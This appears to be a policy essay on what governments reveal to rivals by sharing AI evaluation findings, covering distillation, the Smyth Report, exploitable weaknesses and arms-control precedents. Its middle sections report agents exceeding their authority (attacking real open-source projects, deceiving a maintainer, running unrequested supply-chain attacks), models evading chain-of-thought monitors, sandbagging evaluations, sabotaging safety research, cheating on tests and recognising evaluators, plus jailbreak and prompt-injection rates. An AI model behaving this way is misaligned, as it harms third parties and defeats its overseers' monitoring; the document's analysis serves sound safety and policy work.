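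No model completed the longest chain of attacks, and Liu and colleagues concluded that such attacks were beyond current systems. Two months later, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack. The Shanghai team had no access to Mythos Preview. It also limited every attempt to at most 150 actions, so it may have underestimated the models it did have. Advice on eliciting long attacks could therefore have improved the team's measurements, and Chinese developers could have used it to improve their agents.

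The Shanghai laboratory also reveals a good deal about its own methods. Liu and colleagues name the agent program they used, print part of its instructions and list its tools. They also report failures that could save others some work. For example, reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits the agents had picked up from their own past successes. An American laboratory planning to rely on such reminders could learn this without running the experiment itself.

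Similar work is under way outside Shanghai. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a group of institutes in Beijing, presented another framework for evaluating frontier risks the same month. In November Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI followed with a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A published framework doesn't prove that a developer tests its models well, but Chinese evaluators hardly need American officials to tell them which dangers to test for or that it helps to set thresholds in advance.

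### Why outputs teach more than a score

Distillation shows how much a developer can learn from a foreign model without help from any government. One model, the teacher, answers a large number of questions, and the developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the answers. For each answer, the developer adjusts the student to reduce

```
L = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))
```

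Here x is the question, y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gave that token, given the question and the tokens before it. Every token contributes a correction to the student, and the correction is large when q is low because that token then adds a lot to L.

A score contains nothing for another model to imitate. A result of "six runs out of ten" is one of eleven possible results, so it can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information. If each token of an answer used for distillation carried only a tenth of a bit, a thousand-token answer would carry 100 bits and a billion tokens would carry 100 million. Nobody can train a model on a single surprising "yes", although it may still matter more to a government than all of those tokens.

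Useful sets of answers can be quite small. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, an investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

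American officials say Chinese companies distill American models on a huge scale without permission. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that this lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

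The allegations are specific about what the companies wanted:

- DeepSeek sought reasoning, legal work and the ability to act as an agent.
- Moonshot sought software engineering and mathematics, and used Claude Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3.
- Z.AI sought step-by-step reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

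Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June, only weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot allegedly used Fable 5's answers to help train K3. A developer can add such data late in training, when learning that another model scored highly would be of little use.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

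China rejects the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the commerce ministry, which called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Chen and Li also complain that the American agencies provided no evidence. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports the foreign ministry's reply that Chinese AI results from technological self-reliance.

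Even if the companies did everything the agencies allege, it is unclear whether they broke American law. Distillation uses a model in the normal way, by asking it questions. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on 30 April that it was uncertain whether the laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

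How much distillation has contributed to China's progress is also unclear. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady few months because they copy each new release. But a steady gap could also mean that both sides are improving at a similar rate, and UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed on cyber tasks.

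Comparing distillation with official sharing doesn't require settling the dispute. If the accusations are true, Chinese developers already get far more from American products than they could from a score. If they are false, those developers have come within months of the frontier by their own methods and need hints from American officials even less.

Outsiders can't query unreleased models as they can released ones. Lohn overstated the case in telling the commission that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, because it was not available to try. UK AISI published its test results for Mythos Preview the same month. But those results did not include a large set of the model's answers that could be used to train another model.

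Full transcripts could supply the answers. If ten attempts at a simulated attack used 10 million tokens each, a government that shared the transcripts would hand over 100 million tokens. Much of that might be text the model had read repeatedly, but the rest would show a model without safeguards doing expert work that the commercial version refuses. A rival could train a model directly on that work. The Jiao Tong project suggests that even a modest number of good examples can be useful.

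### The Smyth Report

In 1945 the United States made public which lines of research had led to the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the official account, and the government released it on 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to satisfy public curiosity and to make clear to his scientists what they could and could not discuss.

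Smyth worked under rules that come close to a test of marginal intelligence value. He could include a fact if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it from what they knew and the news that the project had succeeded. He could also include a fact if about fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

Under these rules, Smyth disclosed that the Americans had made plutonium in large graphite reactors. He also described several ways they had separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, including gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. He left out implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, and said little about the chemistry. A reader would learn which factories to build, but not how to solve most of the technical problems of running them.

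A Russian translation of the Smyth Report followed within months, with a print run of about 30,000. The Soviet Union's leading bomb scientists already had much better information from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in June 1945, including the implosion design that the report would omit. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and stresses how badly the project needed uranium, which no document could provide.

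Michael Gordin gives the Smyth Report more credit in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). Very few Soviet scientists could see the stolen papers, but anyone on the project could read a published book and learn how the parts fitted together. An official American account also gave Soviet leaders a way to check the spies' reports, which they feared might be a deception.

The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Americans removed the sentence from the next edition, but the Russian translation reportedly kept it, so somebody in Moscow had probably compared the two American editions and noticed what the Americans wanted to hide.

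A list of successes can also mislead a rival into dismissing methods that aren't on it. The Americans had tried separating uranium in centrifuges and given up. Soviet engineers developed the method anyway in the 1950s, and it turned out to be far cheaper than gaseous diffusion, which the Americans had chosen.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect because the bomb project had been secret, and Smyth's readers went from knowing almost nothing to having an outline of the whole enterprise. AI developers have published papers for years and sell their products to the public, so a Chinese laboratory already knows the outline. An evaluation finding also describes a finished model, while Smyth described how the Americans had made the materials for a bomb. A government's disclosure would be more like Smyth's if it explained which training methods had produced a dangerous ability, but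 a safety warning rarely needs to include that.

The two cases are more alike in what limits a rival's use of such an outline. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and China is short of advanced chips. In both cases, a rival also needs practical skill that is hard to write down. Lohn writes, for example, that the machines that print advanced chips are difficult to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running.

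### Which findings could redirect research

The hypothetical findings below differ in how much they would change what a rival's researchers try next.

| What the sender reports | What the rival already has | Likely effect on its research |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is somewhat better at hacking than the last one | trend lines and system cards | none |
| Agents do better with a larger token budget | the same result in published work | none |
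| A model trained in an unfamiliar way is two years ahead of the trend | perhaps nothing | could move people and chips to the new method |
| A costly training method brought no improvement | its own trials, if it has run any | could cancel a project, rightly or wrongly |
| A particular design of agent doubled success on long attacks | open-source agents | could copy the design within weeks |

Most findings would probably resemble the first two rows. In the other rows, the rival would learn more from the explanation than from the result, and the sender can usually leave the explanation out. A government preparing for a model two years ahead of the trend should know how capable the model is and when others may get something similar, but it can fix its ports without knowing how the developer trained the model.

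Leaving out the explanation gives less protection when the rival can guess it. If American developers had already published hints about a new training method, a sudden jump in capability alone might convince a Chinese laboratory that the method worked. The official approving the finding would need advice from someone who knows what researchers currently suspect, because a list of classified facts would not show which guesses the result might confirm.

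## What findings reveal about exploitable weaknesses

A state with no use for another country's research methods may still want to know where that country's AI fails. Evaluators look for failures, so their findings describe several kinds of weakness, some of which a rival could exploit.

| Weakness | Who could exploit it | How long the knowledge stays useful | Whom disclosure would help |
|---|---|---|---|
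| Safeguards that fail | anyone who can use the model | until the developer repairs them, or indefinitely if people have downloaded the model | the developer, and others with similar safeguards |
| A tendency to act outside its authority | someone who can influence what the agent encounters, though it can do damage with no enemy involved | until the developer retrains or replaces the model, often a few months | everyone who runs that model or a similar one |
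| Security gaps at the developer | intelligence services and skilled thieves | until the developer closes the gap, though a stolen model stays stolen | mostly the developer |
| Flaws the model has found in other people's software | anyone attacking users of that software | until users install a fix, which may be long after one exists | the software's maker, then its users |
| The evaluator's blind spots | developers who want to pass the test, and spies interested in the evaluator | until the evaluator rebuilds the test, perhaps months | other evaluators |

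A single finding can reveal several kinds of weakness. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, which showed that the agents would exceed their authority, that some software had a previously unknown flaw, and that OpenAI's containment had a gap. An official who cleared such a finding for sharing because it seemed to be about the model might overlook the software flaw and the containment gap.

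### Failure rates and reproducible failures

Governments are fairly open about how often safeguards fail. In December 2025 the British government said that UK AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on harmful requests in general) for one generation of models, but several hours for the next, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Readers could learn that safeguards were improving and still breakable, but not how to break one.

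To do that, they would need a reproducible failure, which is a record complete enough for someone else to make the same failure happen again, including the exact input, model version and settings.

The difference matters even when the failure rate is tiny. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent that reads it. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attack had the same independent chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

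```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

At a success rate of 0.21%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 18 at the earlier rate. But the same rate could also mean that about one attack in 480 works every time and the rest never do, in which case anyone with a copy of a working attack would need only one attempt. A rival that knows only the rate can't tell which is true.

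A rival that receives a reproducible failure does not have to find one itself. This may save a state with good specialists only hours or days of work, but the search may be the main obstacle for a criminal who has no specialists. The greater danger in giving a foreign government a working jailbreak may therefore be that it leaks to criminals.

Developers usually need the failing example to fix the fault. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, nobody else can fix it, so sending the example to a foreign government protects no one unless that government's own models have the same fault.

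### Agents that act outside their authority

UK AISI learned by accident that agents may take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations to finish a task. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

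The overall rate of 10 in 122 doesn't describe any of the models well:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Even the separate rates are rough. One run in 35 is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 15%. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

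AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But AISI says it never specifically told them not to use the internet in this way, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within bounds. Simon Willison, a software developer, found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI points out, however, that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

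In September AISI reported on a deliberate test of the same tendency, this time entirely in simulation. Before Astra's release, and with the classifiers again off, it measured how often the model completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) without being asked to. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

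A rival could conclude that the tendency is real and stronger in the newer model, and that clear instructions don't eliminate it. It could not tell how often the commercial version would do the same, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. It also could not be sure that Astra would act this way outside a simulation, since the model may have noticed signs that it was in one.

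The rate also reflects both willingness and skill, because a model has to attempt an attack and succeed to complete one. If Sol had tried as often as Astra but usually failed, the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% would mostly reflect Astra's greater skill. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

OpenAI's own figures seem to show the opposite. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse on a hard hacking task. A foreign government that received only one of these figures could badly misjudge the model.

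A rival could do little with the figure of 29.2%. A description of the situations in which an agent misbehaves would be more useful, because the rival might be able to create those situations for agents working at the other country's companies. But the description would soon go out of date. In an earlier AISI test of whether models continue attempts to sabotage AI safety research, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Mythos Preview 7%, but Opus 4.7 never did.

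### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and developers use a second model to read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and when OpenAI told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

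One of OpenAI's tests measured how well a model can control its own chain of thought when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI treats this as an early warning that a model might learn to hide its reasoning. But it found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed for a task, and a specialised monitor that could also see the model's actions caught almost everything. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, though in a few cases Astra tried to evade them merely because it knew about them.

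A foreign intelligence service could hardly use this finding from outside, since it would first need some control over an agent working inside OpenAI. Chinese developers who monitor their own models in the same way could treat it as a warning. It also gives every government a reason to be more sceptical of low scores. When OpenAI prompted Astra to underperform deliberately in an evaluation, the model could avoid detection, so a low score for a similar model would reassure a recipient less than it might have a year earlier.

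Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on evaluating monitoring systems is less risky than cooperating on evaluating models. That seems right for general results like OpenAI's. A finding about exactly what a particular company's monitor misses would be closer to revealing a vulnerability in the company's defences. OpenAI appears to make a similar distinction, since it abridged and redacted the example of a successful evasion in its system card.

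### Security gaps at the developer

Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in her most restricted tier because sharing them would show more people where the companies are vulnerable. Any of those people might leak the information, which would make theft of a model more likely. But she also thinks other governments could prepare for the misuse of a stolen model if they heard about the theft early, so she leaves open the possibility of sharing less detailed reports.

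The general methods of stealing a model are public. A 2024 RAND study of how to protect model weights catalogued 38 of them. An intelligence service would most like to know which of them would currently work against a particular company. After the July incident, OpenAI could therefore announce that it had introduced stricter isolation and encrypted its saved copies of Astra without helping a thief much, but a list of the systems that still lacked these measures would have been very useful to one.

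A security gap is no longer useful to a rival once the developer closes it, but any theft committed through it before then does permanent damage. A government should therefore be more reluctant to share an unrepaired gap than an unrepaired jailbreak, even if it expects the developer to fix both within the week.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights, as countries already do for cryptography, while each keeps its own security measures confidential.

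### Flaws in other people's software

Some cyber tests use real products. Irregular tested Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a success usually means that the model found a real weakness in something people use. OpenAI's evidence that Astra was Critical also included flaws the model had found in a browser and an operating system. A foreign intelligence service already knows that such products have flaws and probably has people looking for them, so it would gain much more from the name of the faulty component than from confirmation that a flaw exists.

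American officials already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and Britain has an equivalent. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and a 2023 Atlantic Council study found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to Chinese intelligence. If an American official told Beijing about a flaw before a fix was available, American users of the product would be exposed. If the official waited until the maker had released a fix, Beijing would learn little beyond the public notice, although attackers could still use the flaw against anyone who hadn't installed the fix.

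Simulated networks raise the same problem when they run real software. On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The company is fictional, but the agents attacked Windows systems and devised new techniques. Full transcripts of those runs might therefore help someone attack a real company, but the success rate and cost would not.

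Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a joint study could require sharing detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure with the rival. An evaluator may need that knowledge to estimate how much damage a model could do to the infrastructure. Zero Energy mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't reproduce any real organisation, but a faithful copy of a national power grid would raise it.

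### The evaluator's own blind spots

UK AISI's August report also openly describes the institute's own mistakes. AISI had no live monitoring for out-of-bounds behaviour during the evaluation. The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

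Commercial evaluators have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's models reached real systems in four incidents, which the company traced to tests built by a single partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some of its test environments had unintended internet access. When several developers rely on the same evaluator, one error can affect them all.

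Other blind spots affect the scores. AISI found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still believes the models can probably do more than the results show, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

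A developer that expects a foreign government to test its model could exploit some of these faults. In an experiment AISI reported in April, an agent in one of the institute's isolated test environments identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its staff was and reconstructed part of its research history. A developer could train a model that recognises its evaluator to look weaker or better behaved during testing. A detailed list of the clues to the evaluator's identity would make this easier, and it might remain useful for some time, since AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. An intelligence service might also see unreleased models as easier to reach through the evaluator than through their developers.

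But evaluators also benefit more than most when other evaluators disclose their mistakes. After the incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million past transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Any other evaluator could run a similar search knowing only that a supposedly isolated test had been connected to the internet.

### What government evaluators hold back

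When UK AISI set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It also said it would publish only selected results and restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Its first technical results, published that May, referred to the models by colours rather than names.

It has since become more open, at least about cyber tests. Its August report named the models and described their behaviour in enough detail for Willison to write about one case on his blog. But before publishing, it contacted GitHub, where much of the activity had taken place, and other affected parties. This follows a fairly ordinary rule in computer security of telling the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else.

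Public findings on chemistry and biology tend to be much less detailed. The December 2025 announcement says that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do, but it doesn't name a pathogen or a procedure. If a finding named the step where the model helped most, an attacker would know which part of the work to give it. That knowledge also stays useful much longer than knowledge of a software flaw, because the underlying biology can't be patched.

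Evaluations of nuclear risk are even more secretive. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, so even a test's answer key could be secret. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the tests are run by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic doesn't publish. It seems very unlikely that the agency would give Beijing details of a model's failures that it withholds from the model's American developer.

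China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so a model's mistakes in weapons physics would probably teach its scientists little. They might learn more from the questions, which would show what American experts consider hard to discover or important to hide. Bucknall and colleagues warn more generally that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations can expose sensitive national security information. A leak to a country or group without such weapons would be worse, and becomes more likely as more governments hold the file.

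### How much detail a useful warning needs

Withholding all findings about weaknesses also carries a risk, because a rival that deploys similar models is likely to encounter some of the same failures. Chinese and American developers use many of the same training methods, and some Chinese models may have learned directly from American ones. If a Chinese agent attacked an American hospital because its task was too hard, the hospital would be harmed even though nobody in Beijing had intended the attack.

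UK AISI's August incident is a good test of how much a warning has to include. Each row below adds to the one before:

| What the warning says | What a foreign developer could do | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with internet access have attacked outsiders during tests | restrict access and watch agents as they run | almost nothing |
| It happened in a fifth of one model's runs, on hard tasks with classifiers off | judge the urgency and search its own records | learn which model is most prone to it |
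| The agents went after open-source projects and the people who maintain them | warn likely victims and build a similar test | copy the general idea |
| Full prompts and transcripts | repeat the test on its own models | reuse the agents' messages and code |

AISI's remedies for its own evaluations were tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. A developer in Hangzhou could adopt all three after reading the first two rows.

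The same was true of the warning that followed the Zero Energy result. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, fix flaws within hours rather than days, and disconnect old systems they could no longer protect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he admitted none of this advice was new. The result made the advice more urgent. To understand that, defenders needed to know that the attack had worked, but they didn't need to know how it was done.

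A costly response takes more detail and more certainty to justify. A vague but credible warning is enough reason to restrict internet access during tests. Before delaying a product, a developer would want the rates and the test conditions, and would probably want to see its own model fail.

It could do this without the transcripts. AISI says that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how models behave. A general description of the situation, like the one in the third row, should let a competent foreign laboratory build its own version of the test. But if its model behaved well, the laboratory wouldn't know whether the model was safe or the test was a poor copy.

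A defender can't fix some shared faults without the details. If developers in both countries run their agents on the same open-source program and it has a flaw, a government can tell the program's maintainers exactly where it is, and China will get the repair along with everyone else. A jailbreak that works on both American and Chinese models is harder to deal with because no single maintainer can fix them all. Washington could wait until American developers had repaired their models and then send Beijing the working example, but it would give up a way around Chinese models' safeguards that its intelligence agencies might prefer to keep.

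## How the form of an exchange changes what is given away

Two governments that agree to exchange findings still have to decide how much detail to share and when. They could report the result of a single cyber test as one word, a page of scores or thousands of pages of transcripts, and they could send it before or after the model goes on sale.

### Five levels of sharing

The table compares five forms an exchange could take. It assumes that scores are shared without cost and speed figures, which would reveal more about computing power.

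| What the sender shares | Pace | Compute | Methods | Weaknesses | Safety purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and standards | almost nothing, except what worries the sender | nothing | little from standards, perhaps a lot from elicitation techniques | what the sender's tests might miss | safer tests in both countries, with comparable results |
| A yes or no on a threshold, after release | official confirmation | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing | a shared signal to take precautions |
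| Scores, after release | skills that safeguards hide from outside testers | a rough minimum at best | little | how often the model fails, but not how to make it fail | judging how urgent a danger is |
| Scores, before release | days to months of advance notice, or the capability level itself if the developer shelves the model | a rough minimum, for a model no outsider can test | possible confirmation that a new line of research works | the same failure rates, sooner | time to prepare |
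| Transcripts, test items or failure details | a close view of what the model can do | token counts and perhaps speed | examples to train on, and the design of the agent | working attacks and reproducible failures | repairing a shared fault or repeating a test |

The rival's gain doesn't rise steadily from the top row to the bottom. A good elicitation technique could help a rival's developers more than any score, even though test methods, which are all that Bessent has spoken of exchanging, sound the most harmless. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution about sharing a technique if it took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to produce. By that rough standard, an official could freely share a method for isolating a test from the internet, but not a technique that took a team of specialists six months to find.

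Scores give away more before a model's release than after it, because a rival can test a released model for itself. A government could therefore wait until the day of release to send its scores. The rival would get no advance notice of the model, but would learn at once what the model can do with its safeguards off, which outside testers might take months to establish.

What a finding gives away depends on its subject as well as its level of detail. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers who are wary of each other could rely more on sharing alignment results. A developer would report a surprising problem promptly and describe the model's training only in outline, adding more if a whole class of training methods seemed to be at fault. Governments could do the same. Washington might tell Beijing that a model had started hiding its reasoning, but not how well it can hack. However, alignment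 results can't always be separated from capability results. Astra's rate of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks was an alignment result, but it also revealed that the model could carry out such attacks.

### How much a yes or no conveys

Information theory measures in bits how much an answer surprises the person who receives it. If a rival thinks the answer will be "yes" with probability p, a truthful yes or no carries on average

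```
H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)
```

If the recipient thinks "yes" has a probability of 0.9, a "yes" carries only 0.15 bits of information and a "no" carries 3.3. Because "yes" is nine times as likely, the average is about 0.47 bits. If the recipient thinks both answers are equally likely, either one carries 1 bit, the highest average possible for a yes-or-no answer.

Bits measure how surprising a finding is, not how useful it is, as the ports example shows. The last column below gives what a perfect finding is worth to a rival that can spend 20 to prevent a loss of 100.

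| Rival's probability of "yes" | Average bits | Value in the ports example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 8 |

An answer gives a rival 0.47 bits of information whether the rival's prior probability is 0.9 or 0.1. It is worth four times as much at 0.1, because the rival would otherwise leave the ports unrepaired. It is worth most at 0.2, where it gives less than one bit. An answer about whether a model prefers sonnets to limericks could give a full bit and be worth nothing to any government.

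Counting bits is more useful for checking whether a series of coarse answers could reveal a precise result. Four yes-or-no answers can identify exactly how many of ten attempts at an attack succeeded, if the rival can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. If the true result is six, the rival could ask whether the model succeeded at least six times (yes), at least nine (no), at least eight (no) and at least seven (no). A government that wants to reveal only whether a model has crossed a threshold should therefore fix the list of thresholds in advance and not add to it at the recipient's request.

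### How coarse reports leak

Even a single threshold can reveal the priorities of whoever chose it. At the Moscow summit of 1974, President Nixon proposed that neither superpower test nuclear weapons underground above 100 kilotons. Overnight, his Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, learned that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American figure before the Soviets had replied. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), which recounts the episode, notes that outside seismic stations could readily have monitored any of the three limits. In van der Vink and Paine's view, Washington probably settled on 150 because it would interfere least with American weapons work. A Soviet official could have guessed from the overnight change that somebody in Washington wanted to keep testing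 between 100 and 150 kilotons.

If American officials proposed reporting any model that could take over a well-defended network for under $200, their Chinese counterparts might suspect that an American model was close to doing so. Officials can avoid most of this suspicion by using a threshold that is already public, such as OpenAI's definition of Critical, and agreeing on it before they know which models will cross it.

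The date of a notice can also reveal information. If each government has to report within a week of confirming that a model has crossed a threshold, the recipient learns to within a week when the testers reached their conclusion, and may be able to guess which developer's model they were testing. Reporting only on four fixed dates a year would reveal just the quarter a result came from, but would delay results by about six weeks on average. A delay of that length would have used up most of the advance notice that an exchange could have given about Astra. Quarterly reports could not replace the incident channel, because the delay would be a serious drawback for urgent findings.

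Refusing to answer is informative wherever answers are routine. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a new model has crossed a threshold at 0.2. The other government usually answers such questions. When it has nothing to hide it still refuses 5% of the time, perhaps because an official is away or the lawyers are slow, but when the model has crossed the threshold it refuses 60% of the time. After a refusal, the rival should raise its estimate to

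```
(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75
```

In the ports example, this is well above the point at which repairs become worthwhile, so the rival would start work without having received any facts about the model.

The usual way to keep a refusal from revealing the answer is to refuse equally often whatever the truth is. American agencies do this with the "Glomar response", in which they neither confirm nor deny that they hold certain records. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. But a government that refuses often enough to hide its secrets also withholds most of the warnings that the exchange was supposed to provide.

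### What rivals have exchanged before

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar choices when they exchanged information about nuclear weapons. They usually kept the exchanges narrow, though the best-known ones were narrow in different ways.

Permissive action links, the nuclear locks that RAND uses as an example, are the simplest case. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the versions whose basic designs the United States gave the Soviet Union in the early 1960s were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. This was partly luck, because later American locks sat deeper inside the weapon and a full explanation of them would have revealed more. The closest equivalent in AI may be advice on containing agents during a test, which is easy to share when it consists of basic precautions but harder when it depends on a particular developer's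 systems.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 restricted what surveillance flights could reveal by limiting the resolution of their sensors. For ordinary cameras the limit was about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study the tank in detail. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before it took off, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Even with these limits, when the United States announced its withdrawal in 2020, one of its complaints was that Russia appeared to be using the photographs to choose targets among American and European infrastructure.

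Two nuclear explosions in 1988 were meant to settle an argument about measurement. The limit of 150 kilotons had been in a signed but unratified treaty since 1974, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding it. They were estimating the size of Soviet tests from earthquake-like waves, using a formula of the form

```
magnitude = A + B · log(yield) + bias
```

A and B are constants based on past explosions, and the bias corrects for differences in the rock. Americans derived their constants from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites carries the waves better, so a Soviet explosion would look too large without the correction. Without it, the formula gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 American test in Alaska whose announced yield was 80.

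Under the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which required laying an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from many miles away. The two countries also exchanged core samples from their test sites and data on five past explosions each, including the size of each explosion (Los Angeles Times, *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

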